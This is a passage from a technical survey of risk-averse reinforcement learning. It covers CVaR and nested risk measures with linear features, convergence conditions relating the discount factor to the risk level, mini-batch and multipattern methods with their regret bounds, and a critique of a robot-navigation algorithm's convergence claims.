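The combined method also had the highest 20% CVaR in LunarLander. The results are learning curves, without a table of final scores. Other baselines were a risk-neutral gradient, a mixture of a risk-neutral and an adjustable policy, and Kim and Min's earlier policy-gradient method (2024), which also predicts whether an episode will end in the tail. Kim and Min's method failed in the maze and in LunarLander. Luo and Delage suspect that its predictor, which takes the reward so far as an input, is hard for a neural network to learn. Predictive CVaR Q-learning relies on a similar function and has so far worked only with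 tables.

The critic in these tests has ten quantiles, the lowest at the 5% level. In the maze, every starting level between 0 and 0.1 rounds to that quantile, so the average over the tail becomes a single VaR. A disaster with a probability of one in a thousand would barely affect this value, and the agent would have to learn about the disaster from the CVaR gradient, in the few batches where it occurs.

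## Evaluating a fixed policy with linear features

Most of the convergence theorems so far need a table with an entry for every state. Neural networks can handle larger problems, but they come with few guarantees. Linear features are a compromise that is simple enough to analyse. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, describe the standard setup. Every state s has a fixed vector of features φ(s), and its estimated value is their weighted sum,

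V(s) = φ(s)ᵀw.

All states share the weights w, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for others. Even the simplest task for such an approximation, estimating the value of a fixed policy, is difficult under nested CVaR.

### The projected Bellman equation

For a fixed policy and the mean return, the backup is (TV)(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)]. Even if V is a weighted sum of the features, TV usually is not. The algorithm therefore replaces TV with the closest function that the features can represent. It chooses the weights that minimise

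Σ d(s) (φ(s)ᵀw − (TV)(s))²,

where d(s) is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in state s. This step, the projection Π, is a least-squares regression in which frequently visited states count more. A value function that stays the same after a backup and a projection solves the projected Bellman equation, V = ΠTV.

Suppose a process moves between a calm state and a storm, and the next state is the storm with probability 0.05 regardless of the current state. The only feature equals 1 in the calm state and 2 in the storm. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of −1, the estimated values are −1 and −2, and the backup gives 0.9 × (−1.05) = −0.945 in both states. The best fit to this has a weight of −0.945 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2)/(0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 2²) = −0.863. Each further round multiplies the weight by 0.863, so it tends to 0.

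The usual convergence proof for tables, as in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), measures the distance between two value functions by their largest difference in any state. The proof fails with linear features because the projection can increase this distance. In the example, the projection changes a difference of 1 in both states to 0.91 in the calm state and 1.83 in the storm.

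The proof works again if the distance is the square root of Σ d(s)h(s)², where h(s) is the difference in state s. The projection cannot increase this distance, because it is a least-squares fit with the same weights d. Averaging over next states cannot increase it either. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

Σ d(s) (E[h(s′) | s])² ≤ Σ d(s) E[h(s′)² | s] = Σ d(s) h(s)².

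The equality holds because d is the policy's stationary distribution, so if the current state has distribution d, the next one does too. Discounting then multiplies the distance by γ. The projected operator is therefore a contraction with factor γ, as *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also notes. Its fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as far from the true values as the best approximation the features allow.

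If the data come from a different policy, the equality can fail and repeated backups can diverge. Bhandari and colleagues credit Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) with identifying the precise conditions for convergence and giving examples of divergence.

### How nested CVaR magnifies errors

Under nested CVaR, the backup for a fixed policy is

(TV)(s) = r(s) + γ min over ξ of E[ξ(s′)V(s′)],

where ξ is the adversary's reweighting, with factors of at most 1/α. Take two value functions V₁ and V₂, and let ξ be the worst reweighting for V₂. This ξ need not be the worst for V₁, so the CVaR of V₁ exceeds that of V₂ by at most E[ξ(V₁ − V₂)], which is at most (1/α)E|V₁ − V₂|. The same bound holds with the roles reversed. By the argument for the mean, one projected backup can therefore multiply the weighted distance by at most γ/α.

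The projected operator is thus a contraction if γ/α is below 1. At α = 0.05, this condition requires γ below 0.05, so a reward one step ahead has less than a twentieth of the weight of an immediate one.

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, developed this argument for problems where an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a given set. They assume that, for some β < 1, γ times any probability the adversary can pick is at most β times the corresponding probability in the process that generates the data. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, make the same assumption for nested coherent risk measures, where it means that no factor ξ can exceed β/γ. Since CVaR allows factors up to 1/α, the assumption again requires γ/α < 1.

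*Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures* (Köse and Ruszczyński, 2021) obtains a weaker condition by squaring before bounding the factors. The reweighted probabilities form a probability distribution, so the square of the reweighted average of h is at most the reweighted average of h², which is at most 1/α times the ordinary average of h². The squared distance therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/α and the distance by at most 1/√α, so γ < √α is enough. The limit on γ rises to 0.22 at α = 0.05 and to 0.1 at α = 0.01.

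This is still far from the discount factors people use. With γ = 0.95, the condition holds only for levels above 0.9, where CVaR is almost the mean. Mixing the 5% CVaR with the mean does not help much, because the weight on the CVaR would have to stay below about 0.6%.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The storm example shows that the weight can diverge. With a weight of −1, the storm has the lower value, −2, and makes up exactly the worst 5% of next states. The nested backup gives 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 in both states, and the projection turns this into a weight of −1.64. After ten rounds the weight is about −144, although a weight of 0 would represent the correct values and a table would converge. Divergence begins at γ of about 0.55, or about 0.37 if the feature in the storm is 5 instead of 2.

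The cause is a mismatch between two distributions. The regression gives the storm only 5% of the weight, so it can leave a large error there, while the adversary sends the process to the storm every time. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) compares this difficulty to learning about one policy from another policy's data. Its analysis requires a similar restriction on the discount factor, and it notes that it is unclear which state weighting would make a robust projected operator contract.

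### Ways around the condition

The restriction does not apply to some problems and features. The 2013 paper by Tamar and colleagues exempts transitions to terminal states, whose values are known. This helps in optimal stopping problems such as option pricing, where stopping ends the episode. But knowing a state's value exactly is not enough in general. They show that the iteration may diverge if the assumption fails at a single state, even if that state's value is not approximated.

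The reweighting factor also cannot reach 1/α when no transition is rare, because a reweighted probability cannot exceed one. If every possible next state has a probability of at least 0.25, no factor exceeds 4 and γ < 0.5 is enough. But this condition excludes the rare transitions that are usually the reason for choosing a low level α.

Another option is to restrict the features so that the approximator is an averager, which estimates each state's value as a weighted average of a few stored values, with nonnegative weights. A simple case is to group similar states and give each group one value. Such a projection does not increase the largest difference between two value functions across states, so the projected operator contracts for every γ below 1. However, the approximation is coarser and may group a dangerous state with safe ones.

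A different algorithm can also avoid relying on the projected operator. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, freeze the target values for a block of steps, fit the backup of these frozen values, and then replace them. Their analysis treats the fitting error in each block separately and uses the contraction of the exact operator from block to block. This gives an error bound for every γ below 1. The bound includes the approximation error of the features, so it is useful only if the features can fit the successive backups well. The amount of data that suffices for an error of ε grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies this amount by 64.

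Mandal and colleagues prove this for adversaries that must stay within a chi-square distance of the true probabilities, not for CVaR. CVaR would be easier in one respect, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for it contains only an ordinary expectation for each threshold. The chi-square worst case contains the square root of an expectation, which cannot be estimated without bias from a single transition, so Mandal and colleagues need an additional learned variable to avoid this bias.

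### Projected value iteration from samples

When γ/α is below 1, repeated projected backups converge, and the agent can estimate them from a long trajectory. The 2015 method of Tamar and colleagues, projected risk-sensitive value iteration, uses the update

w ← (Σ φ(sₜ)φ(sₜ)ᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φ(sₜ) [ r(sₜ) + γCₜ ],

where both sums run over the steps of the trajectory. Cₜ is the worst-case mean of the next state's value, min over ξ of E[ξ(s′)φ(s′)ᵀw], under the old weights. The formula is a least-squares regression of the backed-up values on the features. Because the agent visits states in proportion to d, the trajectory supplies the right weighting automatically.

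To estimate Cₜ, the algorithm counts how often each next state followed sₜ and solves the adversary's problem for these observed frequencies. For CVaR, this means sorting the observed next states by value and averaging the lowest α fraction. Tamar and colleagues need the adversary's reweighting for their policy gradient, so they also add a small quadratic term that makes the estimated reweighting converge along with the value. This term shrinks as the data grow. The feature weights converge with probability one to the solution of the projected equation as the trajectory and the number of updates grow.

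The counting is a serious limitation in the large problems that linear features are meant for. At α = 0.05, a state with 20 visits or fewer contributes only its lowest observed next value. A state with one visit contributes its only observed next value, just as in risk-neutral learning, so the estimate loses most of its risk aversion if the agent hardly ever returns to the same state. For very large or continuous spaces, Tamar and colleagues suggest kernel density estimation, which pools transitions from similar states. Their experiment is a single choice among three financial assets and does not test the value iteration.

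### Risk-averse temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning updates the weights after every step instead of solving a regression. For the mean, the update is

w ← w + λφ(s) [ r(s) + γφ(s′)ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw ],

with step size λ. The difference in brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between the new target and the old estimate. Köse and Ruszczyński replace the next state's value φ(s′)ᵀw with an estimate of its one-step risk, ρ(φ(s′)ᵀw). They prove that the weights then converge with probability one to a solution of the projected equation for a fixed policy, under these conditions:

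- The policy's state process has a stationary distribution that it approaches from any start.
- The step sizes meet the usual conditions and change slowly.
- The risk estimate is unbiased, and its variance grows at most in proportion to 1 + ‖w‖².
- γ√m is below 1, where m is the largest factor by which the risk measure can multiply a transition probability. For a low-level CVaR this is γ < √α.
- The weights stay bounded. Projecting them onto a bounded set that contains a solution ensures this, as do step sizes fixed in advance together with linearly independent features.

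Köse and Ruszczyński say this is apparently the first rigorous convergence proof for temporal-difference learning with dynamic risk measures, but it gives no rate of convergence. In the storm example with γ = 0.9, where the condition fails, the average update moves a negative weight further from 0.

Since one sampled next state cannot give an unbiased risk estimate, Köse and Ruszczyński draw N independent next states from the current state and compute the risk of this sample. The average of this sample risk differs from the original risk, but they point out that it is also a coherent risk measure, so the algorithm is exact for that measure. They use N = 4 and say that N = 2 would also work well.

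For a low-level CVaR, the substitute can be much less risk-averse than the CVaR itself. The lowest 5% of four draws is the lowest draw, so the algorithm learns the expected minimum of four outcomes. For option A, with its one-in-a-thousand loss of 1000, this is 5.97, compared with a 5% CVaR of −10.2 and a mean of 8.99. The factor m is then at most 4 instead of 20, so γ < 0.5 is enough for convergence. In the storm example, the substitute converges even at γ = 0.9. Drawing more samples brings the measure closer to the CVaR but also restores the instability. Drawing several samples also requires a simulator that can produce several next states from the same state.

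Köse and Ruszczyński also analyse a multistep version, which applies each temporal difference to a fading sum of recent feature vectors. It needs the stricter condition γm < 1, or γ < α for CVaR at a low level α. It converges to the solution of a different equation, unlike in the risk-neutral case.

### Moving 200 vehicles

Their main experiment has 200 vehicles at 50 locations, with random demand for transport between them. There are about 10⁵² ways to distribute the vehicles, but the features are just the number of vehicles at each location, so the agent learns only 50 weights. The risk measure is the mean minus the average shortfall below the mean, rather than CVaR. It can at most double a probability, so the basic method is certain to converge if γ is below 0.71.

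Köse and Ruszczyński ran the method for 20,000 steps with discount factors of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6. In many cases it earned a higher average profit than its risk-neutral counterpart. It was also more likely to be ahead after 200 steps in 207 separate runs with γ = 0.95. The multistep version failed in one case with a slowly fading sum.

The convergence theorem does not explain these results, because only the discount factor of 0.6 is certain to satisfy its condition, the step size was constant, and the policy changed along with the weights. Köse and Ruszczyński suggest that risk aversion makes the method less sensitive to errors in the value approximation. They compared the linear estimates with a full table on a smaller version of the problem, which has 12 vehicles, three locations and only 91 states. The mean squared error of the risk-neutral method was about twice that of the risk-averse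 method. A policy that ignored the future did better than one based on the risk-neutral estimates and slightly worse than one based on the risk-averse estimates.

These results mainly concern average profit in a problem with moderate losses, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. The method may also be less reliable on other problems. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) reports that stochastic temporal-difference methods did not work well on its test example because outcomes in some states were highly random.

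### Static CVaR keeps the backup linear

Static CVaR avoids the restriction on γ, because for a fixed threshold its backup is an ordinary mean. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, add Bäuerle and Ott's running budget z to the state and use features φ(s, z) of both. They maximise the mean return subject to a limit on the CVaR, with a multiplier c that sets the price of violating the limit. In terms of rewards, the agent collects its usual reward at each step and pays c/α times any remaining shortfall when the episode ends. For a starting threshold η, the expected total is

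E[Z] − (c/α) E[(η − Z)₊].

The temporal difference has its usual form, r + γφ(s′, z′)ᵀw − φ(s, z)ᵀw, where z′ = (r + z)/γ and the final penalty counts as a reward. A single observed next state gives an unbiased target. The contraction argument for the mean applies to pairs of state and budget, weighted by how often the policy visits them, so contraction does not require a condition relating γ to α.

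The factor 1/α still appears, but it adds noise instead of causing instability, because it multiplies a final shortfall that may be zero in most episodes. The features also have to capture a bend, because the final penalty is zero for a positive budget and grows steadily as the budget falls below zero. A feature proportional to z cannot represent this.

For a fixed policy, the agent can also learn the whole return distribution with linear features and compute the static CVaR from it, without adding a budget. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a method that learns probabilities on a fixed grid of returns. The amount of data it needs for a given accuracy matches the classical results for learning only the mean with linear features. Accuracy here means the average gap between the true and estimated quantiles. The error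 in the CVaR at level α can be up to 1/α times this gap, so with an average gap of 0.1, the 5% CVaR can be off by as much as 2.

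## Finding a policy with linear features: mini-batch risk and the multipattern model

Nested risk is even harder to handle when the agent must find a good policy instead of evaluating a given one, because it then needs a value for every action, including those it has rarely tried. With linear features, a regression on past transitions can estimate these values, as long as each transition gives a target that is correct on average.

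One sampled next state does not give such a target for a tail measure. If an action leads to a state worth −100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0, the sampled targets average −10, although the 5% CVaR of the next value is −100. For CVaR, an agent can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold η together with the action, but this relies on a formula that many other coherent measures lack. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, by Andrzej Ruszczyński and Tiangang Zhang, keeps the ordinary set of actions and changes the risk measure.

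### The worst of N next states

Like Köse and Ruszczyński's method for evaluating a fixed policy, the new measure uses a batch of N next states drawn from one state and action. Ruszczyński and Zhang define the risk of the action as the expected result of applying a coherent measure to such a batch, so a single batch gives an unbiased estimate. They call this a mini-batch measure, and *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* proves that it is coherent because the measure applied to the batch is coherent.

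The simplest choice is the worst of the N values. In the example, at least one of two draws is −100 with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the expected value of the worse draw is −19. The table also gives the values for option A from the first section, which pays 10 but loses 1000 one time in a thousand.

| Measure | −100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | Option A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (N = 1) | −10 | 8.99 |
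| Expected worst of 2 | −19 | 7.98 |
| Expected worst of 4 | −34.4 | 5.97 |
| Expected worst of 20 | −87.8 | −10.0 |
| 5% CVaR | −100 | −10.2 |

The expected worst of two draws is a different risk measure from the CVaR and does not approximate it. More batches of two make the estimate of −19 more precise but bring it no closer to −100. Larger batches lower the value towards the worst possible outcome, which need not equal the CVaR. For option A, the expected worst of 20 draws happens to be close to the 5% CVaR, but the expected worst of 100 draws is −86.

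In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) show that the worst of N is a weighted average of all the quantiles, with weight N(1 − u)^(N−1) on the quantile at level u. It is also a mixture of CVaRs at every level between 0 and 1. For N = 2, the levels below 5% make up only 0.25% of this mixture, so the measure is mildly risk-averse and depends on the whole distribution.

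With two draws, the measure equals the mean minus half the average gap between two independent outcomes. In the example, the average gap is 18, so the measure is −10 − 9 = −19. Half the average gap is a measure of spread related to the Gini coefficient, and Patel and Ruszczyński point out that the mean–Gini model is one of the oldest ways to trade off mean against risk. They therefore see N = 2 as a reasonable preference in its own right rather than a computational compromise.

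A designer can soften the measure further by giving weight κ to the worst draw and 1 − κ to the average of the draws. This quickly reduces the influence of rare disasters. With N = 2 and κ = 1, option A is worth 7.98, so the agent narrowly prefers option B, which always pays 8. With κ = 0.5, option A is worth 8.49 and the agent chooses it despite the risk.

### Risk as a weighted sum of patterns

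To use linear features, Ruszczyński and Zhang need an assumption about how risk varies between states. In their multipattern model, the features φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a) of every state and action are nonnegative and add up to one. The risk-adjusted value of the next state is

φ₁(s, a) ρ₁(V) + … + φ_d(s, a) ρ_d(V),

where V is the value function of the next step and ρ₁, …, ρ_d are coherent risk measures. These measures are the patterns. The agent does not know them, but they are the same for all states and actions. For example, if a calm pattern assigns −1 to the next step and a stormy pattern assigns −50, an action with features 0.8 and 0.2 has a risk-adjusted next value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−50) = −10.8.

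The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights θ₁, …, θ_d. The Q-function of any policy is then

Q(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) w₁ + … + φ_d(s, a) w_d, with wⱼ = θⱼ + ρⱼ(V).

The agent only has to learn the d numbers wⱼ at each step of the episode. The backup of any value function is a weighted sum of the features, so the model avoids the approximation error that made the projected operator unstable for nested CVaR.

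If every pattern is a mean under some fixed distribution μⱼ over next states, the formula becomes the ordinary expected next value, with transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′).

This is a linear Markov decision process, a standard model in the theory of reinforcement learning with linear features. At the other extreme, a model with a separate pattern for every state–action pair is always exact, but the agent must again learn a table.

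When N is 2 or more, linear transition probabilities do not guarantee that the multipattern model is correct. Suppose one distribution always leads to a state worth −100, another always leads to a state worth 0, and an action mixes them equally. The next value is −100 half the time, so with N = 2 the expected worst draw is −75. If other actions follow each distribution alone, the two patterns must have values of −100 and 0, and their weighted sum for the mixed action is −50. Features that represent mean values exactly can therefore give the wrong risk estimate, and here they make the mixed action look safer than it is.

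### Regression with an exploration bonus

The learning algorithm extends a known method for linear decision processes. Ruszczyński and Zhang state it for costs. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H steps per episode, each episode goes as follows:

1. Working backwards from the last step, the agent forms a target for every recorded action. The target is the reward plus the risk of the N recorded next states, using the newest value estimates for the following step.
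2. It finds the weights w that minimise the sum of (target − φᵀw)² over the records plus a penalty λ‖w‖². This is ridge regression, and the penalty keeps the weights stable when data are scarce.
3. It sets Q(s, a) = φᵀw + β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) and limits the result to the range from 0 to H. The matrix Λ is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records.
4. It runs the episode with the actions that have the highest Q. After each action it draws N next states, records them all, and continues from one of them chosen at random.

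The second term in step 3 is an exploration bonus, which is large for combinations of features that the records hardly cover. If every state–action pair has its own feature, the bonus after n visits is β/√(λ + n). The bonus makes the agent optimistic about unfamiliar actions, so it tries them. The optimistic model in UCB-BQRL has the same effect.

Because step 4 chooses the next state at random, the episodes follow the real transition probabilities. If the agent always continued from the worst draw, it would collect data from episodes much unluckier than real ones.

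Like Köse and Ruszczyński's method, this one needs a simulator, because a robot in the field or a patient in treatment experiences only one next state at each step.

Step 1 also takes a lot of computation, because in each episode the agent has to search again for the best action in every recorded next state. With 5,000 episodes of eight steps and N = 2, this means about 175 million searches. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a "lazy" variant that stores the last best action for each recorded next state. It repeats the search for a batch with a small probability, 1% in their experiments, and otherwise evaluates the stored actions with the new weights. These actions may no longer be the best, so the variant raises their values by the average improvement found in the batches it did search again.

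### Regret and the length of the episode

For K episodes and N ≥ 2, Ruszczyński and Zhang prove that the regret is, with high probability, at most of order

d^(3/2) H N^(H−1) √K,

apart from logarithmic factors. Regret here is the total shortfall in the nested mini-batch value, so it does not measure the tail of the total return. The theorem covers the full algorithm but not the lazy variant, because the remembered actions depend on data that the agent collected later.

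The factor N^(H−1) is shorthand for the sum 1 + N + N² + … + N^(H−1). For H = 8, this sum is 8 at N = 1 and 255 at N = 2. The bound is therefore about 32 times as large at N = 2 as at N = 1, and guaranteeing a given average regret per episode takes about a thousand times as many episodes.

Errors grow this way because taking the worst of N draws can magnify them. Suppose the agent overestimates the value of a disastrous next state by 10 and reaches that state with probability 0.01. The mean is then wrong by 0.1. With two draws, the probability of drawing the disastrous state at least once is 0.0199, so the expected worst value can be wrong by almost 0.2. One step earlier in the episode, the error can almost double again.

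Other risk measures have the same kind of bound, with N replaced by c, the largest factor by which the measure can multiply a probability. In the previous section, this factor determined whether temporal-difference learning was guaranteed to converge. Here episodes have a fixed length, so learning does not diverge, but the factor compounds over the steps of an episode.

| One-step risk measure | c | Factor for H = 8 | Factor for H = 20 |
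|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Half the mean, half the worst of 2 | 1.5 | 49 | 6,649 |
| Worst of 2 | 2 | 255 | 1,048,575 |
| 5% CVaR of a batch of at least 20 draws | 20 | 1.3 billion | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |

The bound is far too loose to plan an experiment with. For eight features, H = 8 and N = 2, even with the smallest constant the theorem allows, it improves on the trivial limit of H per episode only after about 2.5 trillion episodes. Ruszczyński and Zhang note that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general, since earlier work proved a lower bound of the same kind for exponential utility.

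### Assigning workers to jobs

In the first experiment, eight jobs arrive one at a time, and the agent assigns one of eight workers to each. It learns a job's value only when the job arrives, and it can use each worker once. The reward is the job's value times the worker's weight, both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a noisier version, the agent receives the job's full value with a probability equal to the worker's weight and otherwise receives nothing.

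The best risk-neutral policy for this problem is known, so Ruszczyński and Zhang could check whether the algorithm finds it. They trained each version on 5,000 episodes with the noisy rewards and tested the result on 10,000 more. With N = 2, the agent averaged the two draws instead of taking the worse one.

| Version | N | Training time (seconds) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1,150 | 2.4475 |
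| Lazy | 1 | 603 | 2.4477 |
| Full | 2 | 1,907 | 2.4486 |
| Lazy | 2 | 835 | 2.4488 |
| Known optimum | | | 2.4492 |

All four policies are within 0.1% of the optimum, and only the lazy one with two draws is statistically indistinguishable from it. The lazy variant took at most about half the time and was slightly more accurate. Ruszczyński and Zhang suggest that learning is more stable when the agent does not search for a new best action at every update.

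For the risk-averse version, they put equal weight on the mean and the worst of two draws. They prove that, without the reward noise, the linear form of the Q-function is still exact. The best risk-averse policy is then the risk-neutral policy for a problem in which future jobs tend to be worth less. For example, with two jobs left, a risk-neutral agent gives the better worker to the current job if its value is above 0.5, the mean value of the last job, while the risk-averse agent's threshold is 0.417.

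### A bandit problem with a short horizon

In the second experiment, the agent divides three units of capital among five investments at each step. It does not know their average returns, which lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and change from one episode to the next. It learns about an investment only by putting money into it. The 13 features include the estimated mean and standard deviation of each investment and the expected benefit of the information an allocation would bring.

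In four-step episodes, the risk-averse policy had a lower standard deviation than the risk-neutral one and sometimes a higher mean. The advantage was clearer when the agent started with poor prior estimates. Ruszczyński and Zhang attribute this to the crude features and, like Köse and Ruszczyński, suggest that risk aversion makes the policy less sensitive to model errors. In eight-step episodes, the usual trade-off between mean and risk returned.

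| Problem | Policy | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, no reward noise | Risk-neutral | 2.4488 | 0.6076 |
| | Risk-averse | 2.4320 | 0.5848 |
| Assignment, noisy rewards | Risk-neutral | 2.4515 | 0.8822 |
| | Risk-averse | 2.4273 | 0.8713 |
| Bandit, eight steps | Risk-neutral | 13.0104 | 2.4105 |
| | Risk-averse | 12.9604 | 2.3438 |

The changes are small. Without reward noise, the assignment policy lowers the mean by 0.7% and the standard deviation by 3.8%. With noise, it lowers the mean by 1.0% and the standard deviation by only 1.2%. Ruszczyński and Zhang explain that the agent has little control over the risk in the assignment problem. Standard deviation also counts good surprises as risk, and neither problem contains a rare, very large loss.

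The experiments are better evidence for the method than for the theorem, because they mostly use the lazy variant and their features do not add up to one. The assignment runs also use β = 0.1, whereas the theorem would require a value above 500 for a 95% guarantee with eight features. Far less exploration was enough in practice, at least on these two problems.

Patel and Ruszczyński have since replaced the linear features with a neural network and trained it to guide an underwater robot that may be destroyed at any step. On 300 test environments, using N = 2 reduced the downside spread of outcomes. It also improved the mean whenever the simulator differed from the test conditions. They warn that with any approximation of the values, random errors make the worst of N estimates too low on average, because taking the worst tends to select the estimate with the most negative error. This bias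 makes the agent more pessimistic than its designer intended.

They also show that a common shortcut, replacing a probability δ of destruction at each step with a discount factor of 1 − δ, fails under nested risk. The two are equivalent for an agent that maximises the mean. Under the worst of two draws, future reward counts at each step only if the agent survives in both draws, which has probability (1 − δ)². With δ = 0.01, a reward 50 steps ahead keeps 61% of its value under the mean but only 37% under the worst of two.

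### Nested CVaR without a simulator

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, keep the CVaR itself and learn from single transitions. Iterated CVaR is another name for nested CVaR. They assume a linear mixture model, in which the transition probabilities are

P(s′ | s, a) = θᵀφ(s′, s, a).

The agent knows the features φ, which now also describe the next state, and must learn the d weights θ for each step. In the simplest case, the features are the predictions of d candidate models, and θ contains the weights for mixing them.

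For a fixed threshold η, the expected shortfall of the next value is linear in θ:

E[(η − V(s′))₊] = θᵀψ_η(s, a),

where ψ_η(s, a) is the sum of φ(s′, s, a)(η − V(s′))₊ over all next states s′. One observed next state gives an unbiased sample of the left-hand side, so the agent can estimate θ by ridge regression of the observed shortfalls on ψ_η. It then inserts the estimate into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula,

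CVaR_α = sup over η of { η − (1/α) θᵀψ_η(s, a) },

and tries every η on a grid. A grid with spacing ε changes the CVaR by at most 2ε.

Each regression target needs one threshold, and the algorithm uses the one at which its current estimate is least certain. Over time, the data cover every threshold that could matter. The exploration bonus has the same form as in the multipattern method, but with a factor of 1/α because the formula magnifies errors in the shortfall by that amount.

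This method needs no simulator, but the agent must know how the features depend on the next state, and computing ψ_η requires summing over all possible next states. In a very large problem, this is practical only if few next states are possible or the sum has a convenient form. The multipattern method needs features only of the current state and action.

With high probability, the regret is at most of order

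√( α^(−(H+1)) (d²H⁴ + dH⁶) K ),

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At α = 0.05 and H = 8, the factor that contains α is about 720,000. Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which every learner has an expected regret of order at least d√(α^(−(H−1))K), so most of this growth is unavoidable.

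Nested CVaR can be hard to learn because it may depend entirely on states the agent almost never visits. If three transitions in a row each have a 5% chance of going wrong, all three go wrong in only one in 8,000 episodes. But the nested 5% CVaR at the start may depend only on what the agent does after all three have gone wrong. The agent must either wait thousands of episodes for each chance to learn or, with a simulator, start episodes from that point.

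However, the exponent is only about half that in the multipattern bound. With c = 20 and H = 8, the multipattern factor is 1.3 billion. Chen and colleagues bound the sum of the squared errors before taking the square root, which puts the exponential factor under the root. The factor N^(H−1) may therefore be larger than necessary, although no one has proved a smaller one for mini-batch measures.

In a small test with six-step episodes, Chen and colleagues let the agent choose between a safe route, with rewards of 0.5 to 0.6 per step, and a risky one. The risky route pays 1 per step, but each step has a 0.5 probability of leading to a disaster state with no reward. At levels of 0.15 and 0.30, their algorithm had much lower regret over 500 episodes than a table-based method for nested CVaR. A risk-neutral method with linear features accumulated regret at an almost constant rate. The disaster's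 probability is far above both levels, so the test provides little evidence about learning from rare events.

Static risk measures avoid this compounding. In *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add the reward so far to the state and prove regret bounds that grow like √K for a wide class of static risk measures. For CVaR, the risk measure contributes a single factor of H/α, which is 160 at α = 0.05 and H = 8. The result covers the amount of data but not computing time, because the model-based version of the algorithm searches over all plausible models and policies in every episode.

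Exponential utility allows a step-by-step recursion without quantiles. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, work with the exponentials directly, so the backup is an ordinary mean that the agent can learn from a single trajectory. Their method reaches an error of ε with about 1/ε² samples, but the features must in effect sort the states into separate groups, and for Q-learning the constants can grow exponentially with the number of states in the worst case.

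## A robot that must reach a goal without collisions

Robot navigation is a common application of tail objectives. A mobile robot should reach its goal quickly, but the fastest route often passes close to obstacles. Many designers therefore track progress and safety separately, and apply the risk measure only to safety. Safety is measured as a cost, so the worst outcomes are in the upper tail, and the CVaR at level α is the average over the highest α fraction of costs. QR-AVI, an algorithm from 2025, combines progress and safety in a single loss.

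### A penalty on the safety cost

Like QR-DQN, QR-AVI trains a neural network by quantile regression. For each action, the network outputs 32 quantiles of the navigation cost still to come. The risk-sensitive version minimises

λ′ × (quantile loss) + λ × [(CVaR_α(C) − c_max)²]₊,

where C is the safety cost, c_max is the limit the designer sets for its CVaR, λ is the risk weight and λ′ is the weight on the quantile loss. One baseline uses the quantile loss alone. Another penalises the mean safety cost instead of its CVaR.

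The brackets [ ]₊ replace negative numbers with zero, but here they enclose a square, which is never negative, so they have no effect. A policy whose risk is below the limit therefore receives the same penalty as one equally far above it. Taking the positive part before squaring would penalise only excess risk.

To estimate the CVaR, the algorithm draws a batch of 128 recorded steps from its memory. The designers found that these batches contained so few extreme costs that the upper quantiles coincided with the mean, so they used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observed cost and adds up the curves. This produces a smoother tail, but how far it extends depends on the width of the curves rather than on any further data.

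The resulting number is an average over the costliest recorded steps, not a static or nested risk. Those steps come from many episodes and earlier versions of the policy. The number is the same whether a hundred episodes have one violation each or a single episode has a hundred.

### Whether the contraction theorem applies

The designers prove that a risk-sensitive Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ. They measure distance by the average gap between two distributions' quantiles. Their operator combines the immediate navigation cost with γ times the risk of the next state's safety cost, under two assumptions:

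- The risks of two safety-cost distributions differ by no more than the distance between the distributions.
- The navigation cost determines the safety cost, through a bounded function that never enlarges distances.

CVaR at a low level α violates the first assumption, because the CVaRs of two distributions can differ by up to 1/α times the average gap between their quantiles. At α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the proof would give a factor of 19.8. Measuring distance by the largest gap between quantiles avoids the problem, because averaging some of the quantiles cannot enlarge that gap.

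The second assumption is also doubtful. A route through a restricted area can make the same progress towards the goal as a route across open floor, so the navigation cost does not determine the safety cost.

Even if both assumptions held, the theorem would not cover the algorithm used in the experiment. In the algorithm's listing, the network's target is the immediate navigation cost plus the discounted mean cost of the best next action. This target is risk-neutral, and CVaR enters only through the separate penalty. The designers also claim convergence in finite time because the loss is convex. The quantile loss is convex in the predicted quantiles, but training adjusts the weights of a network with two hidden layers, and the loss is not convex in those weights.

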